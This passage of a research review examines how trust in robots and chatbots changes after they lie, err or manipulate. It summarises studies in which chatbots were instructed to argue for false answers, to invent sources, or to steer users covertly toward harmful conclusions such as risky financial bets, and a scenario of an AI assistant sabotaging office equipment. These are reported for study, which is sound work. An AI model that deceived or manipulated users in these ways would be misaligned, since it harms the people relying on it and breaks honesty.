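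The police warning was arguably a well-meant lie, since the assistant's stated purpose was to prevent a crash. It was also paternalistic in the sense discussed above, because the assistant substituted its judgement of the risk for the driver's when a friend's life was at stake. People judge robots' lies differently depending on their purpose. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* reports a survey of nearly 500 people that measured approval rather than trust. Respondents were fairly tolerant of a robot that lied to spare a patient emotional pain, but strongly disapproved of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed.

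### What an explanation adds to good conduct

A robot can also regain trust by working properly again. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that refused a call for help halfway through. It told half of them "I'm busy" and truthfully told the rest that it first had to help someone leave the building. In both versions, it came back after 30 seconds and cooperated until the end. Participants periodically rated their trust from 1 to 10.

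| The robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| It must help someone first | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the immediate drop in trust, but participants who had received it regained almost all of what they had lost. Those who had been told only that the robot was busy regained about half. Their recovery gives a rough estimate of how much trust the robot's good conduct restored with almost no explanation, although some of it may be due to the passage of time.

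A longer trust questionnaire, which participants completed before and after the game, gave less encouraging results. Scores fell by 6.35 points among those who were told "I'm busy" and by 5.79 points among those who received the explanation. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the larger fall was statistically significant, but a difference of about half a point between the two falls is not evidence that the explanation helped. The repeated single question may be more sensitive to events in the game than the questionnaire, or the explanation may have changed participants' momentary feelings about the robot more than their settled opinion of it.

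The participants could not confirm that anyone needed rescuing. A false explanation with the same wording would presumably have worked equally well, as the claim about the closer exit did. This limits what we can learn from any of these experiments about trust repair after a lie, because an explanation helps only if people believe it, and an exposed lie gives them a reason to doubt it.

In *When Robots Say No*, Webb and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and gave various reasons. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust best, and blaming a lapse of integrity repaired it least. A deceptive robot, or its manufacturer, therefore has a strong incentive to offer the reason hardest for the user to check.

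A sad facial expression may make a robot's apology more convincing. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a real four-legged robot on tasks based on building sites. When the robot failed, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for another chance. Participants then regained 44 per cent of their lost trust in the material delivery task and 38 per cent in the information-gathering task. These figures measure recovery after the whole display, so they don't show how much the face added to the apology or how much trust would have returned without either. Most of the recovery came from ratings of how the robot communicated. Ratings of its competence recovered only partly, which is sensible, since an apology doesn't make a robot better at its task.

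### Conduct against words

None of these experiments properly tests the common claim that deeds repair trust better than words. A proper test would give one group a robot that apologizes but doesn't improve, and another group a robot that improves without saying anything. In Robinette and colleagues' evacuation experiment, late promises persuaded people before the robot had done anything better, while further errors outweighed the apologies for the wrong boxes. Words seem able to win a robot a second chance, but whether they do more than that depends on how the robot then performs.

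The closest evidence on conduct after a breach of good faith comes from an abstract listed by CPS-VO, an online archive of research on machines controlled by software. It describes an experiment in which a partner, sometimes a robot, betrayed people's trust and then behaved well again. The later good conduct repaired people's opinions of the partner's performance, but not of its process and purpose, which correspond roughly to integrity and benevolence. The theory of character behind the tax-return experiments predicts this result.

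If the same is true of lies, a robot caught lying could win back confidence in its navigation by navigating well and still not be believed when it warns of police ahead. No experiment has tested this by following a robot's exposed lie with a long run of honest statements. Sebo and colleagues came closest, but their game lasted only ten one-minute rounds, and Echo got only one later power-up and so had only one chance to keep its word.

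The most serious gap in this research is that hardly any robot study has followed trust for days. The sessions run by Kox and colleagues took about 45 minutes and Webb and colleagues' game took about 20, so "recovery" here means a change within one sitting. The harm was also mostly simulated. Nobody was in danger from the fire, the bomb or the delay in reaching the hospital, and people may forgive a robot more easily when they lose only points by its failure.

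Rezaei Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*, proposed a search-and-rescue task in which the robot's moral and performance failures would cause equal losses, so that the effect of its motive could be separated from the effect of the size of the loss. But many researchers are still refining apologies for honest errors. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, plan to test whether a joke helps after a warehouse robot's mistake. They expect that it will help after a minor error but may backfire after a serious one.

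## Experiments with chatbots that mislead their users

How much trust a chatbot loses by misleading people depends first on whether they find out. The breach was obvious to participants in the robot experiments, because they saw that the box was wrong or learned on arrival that there had been no police. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually doesn't know the answer, so she will have difficulty recognizing a false one.

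### Wrong answers with and without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, one at a time, and could change their answer after each discussion.

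The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four discussions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured her reliance on it, rather than her stated trust, by recording whether she adopted its answer.

The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each discussion, while the 128 in the second did not. In the third, 420 students were randomly assigned to receive this feedback or not, and some of them got only a one-line hint from the chatbot instead of a discussion. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one that the student felt unsure about, but in the third it was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence.

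| Students who adopted the chatbot's answer to the fifth question | Chatbot previously always right | Chatbot previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: feedback, unsure | 95% | 61% |
| Second experiment: no feedback, unsure | 90% | 89% |
| Third experiment: feedback, confident | 67% | 21% |
| Third experiment: no feedback, confident | 38% | 48% |
| Third experiment: feedback, hint only | 25% | 6% |
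| Third experiment: no feedback, hint only | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce the chatbot's persuasiveness. In the third experiment, it persuaded more students than the chatbot that had always been right, though this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.35).

With feedback, students relied much less on the chatbot that had always been wrong, but many still followed it when they were unsure of their own answer. In the first experiment, 61 per cent did so, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. The ratings alone would have greatly understated the chatbot's remaining influence.

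Feedback also made a previously honest chatbot more able to mislead students. In the third experiment, the chatbot's answer to the fifth question was always false, and students began about 95 per cent sure of the correct answer. After four discussions in which feedback had confirmed the chatbot's honesty, it persuaded 67 per cent of them to abandon that answer. When the chatbot had been equally honest but students had received no feedback, it misled only 38 per cent. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is mostly lost rather than gained, but these two figures suggest that confirmed honesty can also raise it. None of their planned tests compared these two conditions directly.

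Students could sometimes tell when the chatbot was wrong. In the third experiment's early discussions without feedback, when the chatbot disagreed with a student, it persuaded the student 81 per cent of the time if its answer was true and 48 per cent if it was false. Yet students who had resisted several false answers were no warier of the chatbot later. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. They apparently needed someone else to confirm that they had been right before they lost trust in it.

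The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants arguing for whichever answer the researchers assigned them. All 263 people receiving advice also got feedback. On the final question, GPT-5 persuaded 90 per cent of the people it advised if its earlier advice had always been right, and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent.

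Jones and colleagues did not tell participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI system, and 53 per cent of those who had talked to a person thought it was an AI system. The results therefore do not establish that people forgive errors more readily in a person than in a machine. The researchers suggest instead that human advisers often argued badly even for correct answers, so participants had little trust in them to begin with, even when their record was good.

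These experiments have limits as evidence about lies. The feedback showed participants that an answer was false, but they learned only in the debrief, after the last measurement, that the chatbot had been instructed to mislead them. They also earned nothing for correct answers, so they may have gone along with the chatbot more easily than someone deciding about her health or savings. The chatbot never followed a run of wrong answers with a run of right ones, so the experiments measured the loss of reliance but not its recovery.

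### A hidden aim revealed during the conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that shows users during the conversation what a chatbot is trying to do to them. In the study, 488 adults in the United States asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they had expressed little certainty about. The chatbot had instructions to steer them towards a harmful conclusion without revealing that it had an agenda. For example, it would encourage someone who asked about managing money to take large financial risks.

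The whole conversation was deceptive in the sense used here because the chatbot's apparent purpose, to give helpful advice, was false. But not every manipulative reply was a lie, since the chatbot could use tactics such as flattery and appeals to authority.

About half the participants saw an ordinary chat window. After the chatbot's third reply, the others saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and participants could open the reply to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. The labels came from a plan the chatbot had to produce before writing each reply, so the interface did not have to infer the tactics.

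Without warnings, participants moved 15.3 points towards the harmful conclusion on a 100-point scale. With warnings, they moved 3.3 points. After the conversation, they also rated the chatbot:

| Rating out of 7 | Without warnings | With warnings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | −1.51 |
| Ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | −1.78 |
| Sincere | 4.51 | 2.89 | −1.62 |
| Reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 | −1.55 |
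| Capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | −1.00 |
| Participant plans to act on some of its advice | 4.24 | 3.23 | −1.01 |

The warnings lowered ratings of the chatbot's character more than ratings of its ability, as one would expect if participants saw an integrity violation. But they also lowered perceived capability by a full point, even though nothing in them implied that the chatbot lacked skill. A system that can steer people without their noticing is arguably very capable. Kim and colleagues likewise found that an accusation of dishonesty made a job applicant seem less competent.

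Smith and colleagues then told all participants that they had instructed the chatbot to manipulate them, revealed its aim and asked them to rate its advice again.

| Rating of the advice out of 7 | Without warnings: before and after the debrief | With warnings: before and after the debrief |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91, then 3.93 | 3.76, then 3.15 |
| Helpful | 4.74, then 4.09 | 3.70, then 3.29 |
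| Biased | 4.30, then 5.28 | 5.55, then 5.85 |
| Participant plans to act on some of it | 4.24, then 3.63 | 3.23, then 2.81 |

Participants who received no warnings learned of the deception only at the debrief. Their ratings of the advice then fell. But even when both groups had the same information, these participants rated the advice 0.78 points more accurate than those who had known during the conversation, and they were more inclined to act on it.

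Revealing the deception after the conversation did not have the same effect as revealing it during the conversation, for several possible reasons. The participants without warnings had already moved towards the harmful conclusion, so the advice may have seemed more sensible to them. They had also missed the detailed evidence in the labels, and may have wanted to be consistent with the answers they had given minutes earlier. Smith and colleagues did not measure participants' beliefs again after the debrief, so it's unclear how much of the 15-point shift remained.

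The design also can't show how much the deception itself lowered trust, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot and there was no honest one for comparison. The rating of 5.02 is not a normal level of trust, since some participants may have noticed the manipulation without a warning. A warning might also lower trust in an honest chatbot, just as an unproven accusation lowered trust in the job applicant. The researchers would have needed to place some false warnings on honest advice to separate the effect of being manipulated from that of reading an accusation.

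Participants gave their first ratings before learning that the researchers had arranged the manipulation, though they may well have guessed, since the manipulation was labelled and the study was paid. They gave their second ratings after learning this, and might have been less angry with the chatbot than if a company had used it to sell them something. Both sets of ratings were given within a single half-hour session, and neither the ratings nor the shift in belief shows whether anyone would have acted on the advice.

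### Apologies and corrections after a chatbot's error

The research on repair concerns false statements that researchers presented as errors. In Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues' *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people read three short conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, the chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking. In another, it suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, and she asked whether it would have said the same to a boy. In the third, it cited an article, and Alice found that the article did not exist.

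Participants chose between two apologies at a time. In the plain apology, the chatbot said only that it was sorry. In the empathic one, it acknowledged the trouble it had caused, and in the explanatory one, it said how the error had happened. Each apology came with the same successful correction. Participants preferred the explanatory apology when the chatbot had given the wrong time and the empathic one when it had given biased career advice. They had no statistically reliable preference when it had invented an article.

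Of these cases, the invented article most resembles a lie, because the chatbot made up a specific source that anyone would take to be real. It explained that it generates responses from patterns in its training data "without real-time verification", and then recommended another article. That explanation applies equally to the second article, so a careful reader who accepts it has a reason to check that one too. An explanation of an honest error repairs trust best when the cause it gives no longer applies, as with the time zone confusion that led to the wrong booking time.

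Some participants distrusted explanations in general. About 12 per cent of the reasons people gave for rejecting an explanatory apology were that it made excuses or shifted the blame, and 7 per cent were that it made the chatbot less credible. Ashktorab and colleagues also found that participants were more willing to trust the chatbot to answer correctly the next time after the wrong booking time than after the invented article or the biased advice.

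The only question about future trust concerned the error, not the apology, so the experiment shows which apologies people like but not which ones restore trust or reliance. Participants also had not asked for the article themselves or lost time looking for it.

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, came closer to testing trust repair. They had 120 people chat for about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot called Drew. Drew asked about their day and favourite food, then told them something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, a second chatbot called Dr Kerry or a web page.

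| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness (out of 7) | Drew's expertise (out of 7) | Fall in belief in the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections reduced the false belief about equally. People accepted a correction from Drew, the chatbot that had just misinformed them, as readily as one from an independent source. This is only a modest sign of renewed trust in Drew's word, because Drew also presented evidence, which participants could have judged on its merits.

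Participants rated Drew about 0.8 points more trustworthy when it corrected itself. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility, but they did not measure credibility before the error or include a version of Drew that made no error. Drew may have lost trust in every group, but lost less when it corrected itself. The self-correcting Drew also had an extra chance to show that it knew the facts, which could explain some of its advantage in perceived expertise. The published test statistics imply that the analysis covered only about 102 of the 120 participants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

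When Drew corrected itself, people who had told it more about themselves changed their beliefs more. This relationship was absent when the correction came from elsewhere. Sen and Lee recommend building rapport so that users will accept later corrections. The effect may matter more after a lie, when rapport could also lead users to accept a false account of what went wrong.

Neither study tested a chatbot that admitted to deceiving someone, and it would be risky to assume that self-correction works as well in that case. Drew's correction of a fact gave people evidence of good faith, but a chatbot that said it had known the truth all along would be showing them the opposite. The robot that admitted inventing the police warning also did worse than the one that said only that it was sorry.

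### Whether users see a lie or a malfunction

A user's response to a false statement from a chatbot can depend on why she thinks the chatbot made it. If she thinks the chatbot is ignorant, she should ignore it on that subject. If she thinks it is trying to mislead her, she should distrust it on any subject where it might have the same aim, including those it knows well.

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the chatbot could have answered the questions correctly, but it argued for false answers because the researchers had told it to. At the end of the first experiment, students rated how likely it was that any false statements were errors and how likely it was that someone had instructed the chatbot to argue for a wrong answer.

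| Chatbot's earlier answers | Errors (out of 7) | Instructed to mislead (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Right half the time | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Always wrong | 5.7 | 5.9 |

Students who had seen more false answers considered both explanations more likely, but did not favour one over the other. They had some reason to suspect deception, because the consent form had said the study would involve it. People get no such warning in most real conversations with chatbots, so they may be more inclined to attribute false answers to error.

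The choice of questions may explain their indecision. When the chatbot was always wrong, two of its first four answers contradicted something the student had confidently got right, and the other two agreed with something she had confidently got wrong. She would naturally think a mistake was honest if she had made it herself.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a student thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the chatbot is deliberately misleading her, and that otherwise it is guessing. A guessing chatbot has a one in sixteen chance of getting four two-answer questions wrong, so after four errors she should put the chance of deception at 64 per cent. If she thinks the two questions that fooled her would fool any honest adviser, only the other two errors count as evidence, and the chance is 31 per cent.

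Motive may also matter. Nobody gained if a student got a physics problem wrong, so she had little reason to suspect that anyone wanted her to. A customer would have more reason for suspicion if a shop's chatbot told her three false things that all led her to a more expensive model. Errors that consistently favour the same party are hard to explain as malfunctions, even if each one looks accidental by itself.

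Users can also become suspicious without knowing that an answer is false. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who received no feedback rated the chatbot that was always wrong as more deceptive than the one that was always right, although they did not think it had made more errors. The way it argued may have made them suspicious, since the chatbots used less mathematics when defending a false answer and more often conceded that the student's view was understandable. But the second experiment found no such difference in perceived deception, and suspicion did not reduce reliance in either experiment.

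Stating the chatbot's aim explicitly has a clearer effect. Smith and colleagues added labels to the chat window that warned users what the chatbot was doing and why, and users who saw them had much less trust in its good intentions. Even so, fewer than 5 per cent of the 1,927 messages these users sent questioned the chatbot's motives, while 28 per cent disputed what it had said. Some of the messages were sent before the first warning, which makes the low share about motives slightly less surprising.

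Who reveals the falsehood also matters. Sen and Lee did not ask participants to rate Drew's intentions, but some discussed them in their comments. One participant who had heard Drew correct itself thought it had believed its original statement and had then been willing to check. Another, who received the correction from Dr Kerry, decided that Drew had been friendly only to hide its wish to lie. Drew had made the same kind of false statement to both, after the same kind of friendly conversation. A speaker who volunteers a correction shows that he wants the listener to know the truth, but if somebody else makes the correction, he might have let her go on believing the falsehood.

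These are only a few comments, but the suspicion of Drew's friendliness makes sense. Friendliness is evidence of goodwill, but once listeners learn that the speaker did something a well-meaning person would not do, it can look like part of the trick. A chatbot designed to be likeable may therefore lose more trust if users come to see its falsehood as deliberate.

Many people don't think a chatbot can have intentions. In the apology experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues, participants gave chatbots an average of only 2.39 out of 7 on a scale covering consciousness, free will, intentions and similar qualities. When asked who controls what chatbots do, 31 per cent referred to the people who make or use them. Someone who holds this view could still feel deceived by a chatbot, but she would blame the company. An apology from the chatbot might then do little for her, because it wouldn't come from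 the company she holds responsible.

None of these four studies gave users the same false answer but different explanations of why it was false. Ferrin and colleagues did this with the chief executive's promise, and Kox and colleagues did something similar with the robot guide and the bomb. The method would be easy to adapt to chatbots. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, for instance, some students could read on the feedback screen that the chatbot had made a mistake, and others that it had instructions to mislead them. Comparing how many students in each group followed its next answer would show whether people rely less on a chatbot that lied than on one that made a mistake.

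### What happens after the conversation

All four studies ended within one session. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, discussions with the chatbot averaged little more than a minute each, and Sen and Lee measured trust in Drew shortly after the correction. None of the studies followed up with participants days or weeks after revealing a deception, so they don't show how fast trust in a lying chatbot recovers or at what level it settles.

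Sen and Lee plan to follow users over a longer period. To study recovery after a lie, researchers would have to tell users that the falsehood was deliberate, let them keep using the chatbot, and show them which of its later answers were true. Students who received no feedback relied no more on a chatbot that had been right four times than on one that had been wrong four times, so users may not trust a chatbot more after it stops lying if they cannot check its answers.

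## Whether distrust spreads from one AI system to others

Someone who catches a chatbot lying may also trust other chatbots less, even ones that have never told them anything false. This spillover could make a lie far more harmful, because so many people use other systems. Suppose that news of a lie lowers trust in the chatbot that told it by 30 points among its one million users. If a tenth of that fall spreads to other AI systems with 50 million users, each of those users loses 3 points of trust. The total loss is then 150 million points for the other systems and 30 million for the chatbot that lied. Its maker bears only a sixth of the damage, so it has too little reason to prevent the lie.

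Distrust may reach some systems and stop short of others. From nearest to furthest, it could affect:

- the chatbot's other answers in the same conversation
- the same model in other conversations and products
- later versions of the model
- the company's other products
- all AI systems

How far distrust should spread depends on the cause of the falsehood. There are several reasons the shop's chatbot might have denied having a cheaper model in stock, and each gives grounds to doubt a different set of systems.

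| Why the chatbot denied it | What else has the same problem |
|---|---|
| The stock list was out of date | Anything that uses the same list |
| The shop told it to | The shop's other chatbots, and perhaps its staff |
| The developer's training made the model prone to deceive | Other products that use the model, and perhaps later versions |
| Training methods common to the industry have this effect | Most AI systems |

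A customer who doesn't know the cause has to guess how far to extend her distrust.

### From one task to another

People carry their opinion of an AI system from one task to the next, even when its performance on the first does little to predict its performance on the second. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Participants who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Some of that link may reflect general optimism about AI. Within each task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they would have under Bayes' rule.

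*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) shows that a single foolish-looking error can damage a system's whole reputation. When someone fails an easy sum, we reasonably expect them to fail a hard one too. People apply the same reasoning to AI, although AI and people often struggle with different problems. An early version of ChatGPT solved 82 per cent of the 414 maths problems in the study, while people solved 67 per cent. A problem's difficulty for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

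Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a hard problem, saw its result on a different problem, and then estimated again. Their estimates fell further if it had failed at a problem that was easy for people. The published regression implies that failing a problem that 9 per cent of people got wrong lowered estimates by about 5 percentage points more than failing one that 77 per cent got wrong. The difference was about 11 points when participants judged a human test-taker, so easy failures affected their judgements of the AI less.

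In a field experiment, 905 current or expectant parents saw real conversations in which a parenting chatbot gave useless answers. Some answers were on the right subject, such as advice on where to fit a car seat when the user had asked which one to buy. Others were equally useless but stranger, such as a recommendation for baby food. The strange answers lowered trust by 75 per cent more. Afterwards, 39 per cent of the parents who had seen the strange answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49 per cent of those who had seen the on-topic ones. Only 1.3 per cent of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3 per cent of the second (about 15) went on to use the chatbot, so the effect on actual use is much less certain.

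These were errors, and a lie is not evidence of low ability. But according to the theory of character behind the tax-return experiments, people make a similar inference about honesty, concluding from one dishonest act that a person is dishonest. A user who reasons this way about a chatbot would doubt all its answers, including those where a lie would serve no purpose.

A humanlike design may encourage such sweeping judgements. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people chose between AI and human solvers for two kinds of maths problem, and the AI was better at only one kind. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34 per cent chose it for both kinds, compared with 15 per cent when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Those people had too much confidence in the AI, but the same habit of judging a system as a whole could also make distrust spread further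 after a lie.

### From one assistant to all AI systems

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested whether one AI system's misconduct lowers people's opinion of others. In their first experiment, 720 people read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a person, in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for late work. This disrupted its colleagues' work, and managers scolded many of them. In the neutral version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and did its job.

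Participants then rated the assistant and its group, either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. They rated how likely each was to act immorally, for example by doing something illegal against an authority's orders. They also rated how likely each was to act well and how much moral concern each deserved.

The second experiment, with 684 people, made the assistant less typical of its group by giving it a name, Ezal. Participants rated both "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The table shows how likely they thought each group was to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

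| Group | After the neutral act | After the sabotage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human personal assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first experiment, the assistant's conduct explained about 13 per cent of the variation in ratings of its group, after allowing for the other factors. The spillover was not reliably larger for chatbots than for people (*p* = 0.07). In the second, misconduct affected opinions of the wrongdoer's group only when the wrongdoer was an AI. This difference between AIs and humans was reliable but modest, explaining about 4 per cent of the variation. When Ezal was an AI, the sabotage raised Ezal's own rating by 2.79 points, and the effect on ratings of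 AIs in general was about two-fifths as large. The average rating of how much moral concern AIs deserve also fell, from 4.28 to 3.65.

The assistant planned to use the damage from its sabotage as an excuse, which implies some deception, but participants read no false statement, and most of the harm came from the software. Manoli and colleagues also did not measure trust. Expecting AIs to act immorally is close to doubting their integrity, but no participant had to decide whether to rely on another AI system.

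Manoli and colleagues conclude that people judge AIs as a group more harshly than humans as a group after one member does wrong, and suggest this is because AIs seem more alike. The averages also fit a less worrying explanation. Participants already thought humans fairly likely to behave badly, so one more bad human gave them little reason to change their view. They had a better opinion of AIs, and even after the sabotage they thought AIs less likely than humans to act immorally. People have also known far more humans than AI systems, and a single case should change an opinion more when that opinion rests on less experience. If this explains the contrast, the spillover should shrink as people use more AI systems.

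### Errors by government algorithms

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) provides stronger evidence that perceived similarity matters. It reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people. In one, participants read a news article in which either an algorithm or a person cut a disabled Arkansas woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. People who worked or had trained in technology showed a similar gap when they read about false accusations of benefit fraud (5.30 against 4.78).

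In another study, participants rated the algorithms doing such work as more alike than the people doing it, with averages of 5.60 and 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected errors. But participants rated similarity after predicting the next failure, so some may have been justifying their prediction.

In a further study, Longoni and colleagues told some participants that states use different contractors and that their algorithms have little in common. This lowered the rating for the next algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. The information did not affect expectations about people, presumably because participants already knew that people differ.

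That result also answers an objection to the other comparisons. Everyone in the main studies read about a failure, so a higher rating for the next algorithm could mean only that people already expected algorithms to make more errors. Here, everyone who read about an algorithm read about the same failure, but those who learned that algorithms differ expected fewer errors from the next one.

The gap also disappeared when the next algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. Participants rated the chance of error at 4.30 for this arrangement, 5.39 for an algorithm alone and 4.60 for a person. Longoni and colleagues argue that including a person stops people from grouping the system with other algorithms. But participants may equally have expected the person to catch the algorithm's mistakes, while still distrusting the algorithm. In a separate study, the effect was stronger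 among people who felt uncomfortable with new technology.

The failures may also affect what people do. Parents who had read about an algorithm's errors said they would be less likely to apply for family benefits if their own state used an algorithm. On a scale where 7 meant unlikely to apply, they averaged 3.97, compared with 2.93 among parents who had read about a person's errors and imagined a person handling their claim. Some of that difference may reflect a dislike of being assessed by algorithms, even accurate ones.

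All these cases involved errors, not lies. A wrong calculation may result from a method that other agencies also use, which gives people some reason to doubt those agencies' algorithms too. A lie suggests a motive, which may belong to a single company. If so, distrust might spread to fewer companies after an exposed lie than after an error, but be stronger toward the company's own products.

### Whether people blame the model or the company

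Research on blame gives some indirect evidence of where distrust would spread. People who blame a company for an AI system's lie have reason to distrust everything the company makes, while those who blame the system itself may be more inclined to distrust AI in general.

Whether distrust spreads depends partly on who chose the harmful act. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had about 160 people read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts for a user. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the AI's blame at 47 out of 100 and the user's at 87. When the user had only asked for money and the AI had chosen to hack, the ratings were 74 for the AI and 50 for the user. By the same reasoning, a customer would probably blame mainly the shop if the shop had told its chatbot to deny that a cheaper model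 was in stock, but might blame the chatbot if it had lied on its own initiative to meet a sales target.

People who blame an AI's developer do not necessarily blame the AI less. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story. Participants considered the developer a major cause of the harm and gave the user a smaller role, but did not reduce the role they gave the AI. A scandal could therefore damage trust in both the company and AI systems in general.

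When people notice that a chatbot is manipulative, many blame the company. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), 22 participants held the company responsible when a chatbot presented itself as an authority, while 8 blamed the model and 2 blamed the user. Participants who missed the manipulation or considered it normal were more likely to blame the model or the user. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) reports that many users of the companion chatbot Replika blamed its maker, Luka, for the chatbot's sexually explicit behaviour, and that reviews often mentioned the company's marketing.

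But people who first blame an AI system may later shift some of that blame to the victim or the user, rather than all of it to the company. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for accidental harms, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Just over a third gave the AI system some of the fault. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of its share went to the victim or the user. These were negligence cases, and jurors may be less willing to blame a victim whom a company deliberately deceived.

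Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found little sign that describing AI in humanlike terms affects whom readers hold responsible. In an experiment with 815 people, those who read about AI in humanlike terms changed their views on responsibility about as much as those who read the same material in plainer language. Texts that warned of AI's dangers did change people's views of AI. However, the humanlike and plainer texts were neutral explanations of the technology, so wording could still matter in reports of an actual lie, where a journalist might write either that a chatbot lied or that a company's software produced a false statement.

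### New versions and rival products

Manoli and colleagues and Longoni and colleagues provide only indirect evidence on whether distrust of a system carries over to its later versions, because neither study asked about them. If beliefs carry over between versions as they did between tasks in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, a 30-point fall in one version's perceived accuracy would lower people's expectations of the next by 9 to 12 points. People might also be slow to raise those expectations, since participants in the experiment revised their estimates cautiously. This is a rough guess because a new version, unlike a new task, gives people a reason to expect change.

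How much distrust carries over to a new version probably depends on why the old one said something false. A new version can credibly fix a faulty stock list or a tendency that came from training, but not a shop's willingness to instruct its chatbot to lie, because the same shop will write the next instructions. Users also learn about improvements mainly from the company. In the study of state algorithms, people accepted the researchers' statement that the algorithms differed, but users may be less willing to believe a company they think has already deceived them.

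Whether distrust of one company's chatbot spreads to its rivals depends largely on whether people think of chatbots as algorithms or as brands. In a study of 299 people by Longoni and colleagues, participants considered wrong benefit calculations and rated the chance of a similar failure at 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. They attributed the brand's failure mainly to human decisions. If users see a chatbot's lie as its maker's decision, they may not extend their distrust to other companies' chatbots.

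Technical knowledge doesn't seem to help people make such distinctions. In one study by Longoni and colleagues, participants took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and high scorers generalised from the algorithm's failure as much as low scorers. But the test did not cover everyday experience with AI products, and few participants had probably compared several benefit algorithms. Many people can now compare chatbots directly, since Nguyen and colleagues report that almost half of American adults had used one by June 2026. Experience could teach them that the products differ, or that they share faults, such as inventing sources, which would give them good reason to suspect other chatbots too.

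Whether distrust spreads may also depend on what the lie is about. Longoni and colleagues cite earlier research on brands, in which a scandal spread to competitors if it concerned something typical of the whole product category. A scandal about Burger King's meat, for example, could also damage Wendy's. By the same reasoning, a lie that seems to result from standard training methods should hurt rival chatbots more than a lie that a single shop instructed its chatbot to tell.

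Higher sales after a competitor's scandal do not show that distrust failed to spread, because a company can gain customers even while people trust it less. Suppose a user trusts two chatbots equally, at 70 out of 100, and one of them lies to her. Her trust in that chatbot falls to 30, and her trust in the other falls to 60. She now has a good reason to switch to the second chatbot, although she trusts it less than before. If enough users switch instead of giving up chatbots altogether, the second chatbot's sales will rise.

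## Records of real deceptions by people, firms and AI systems

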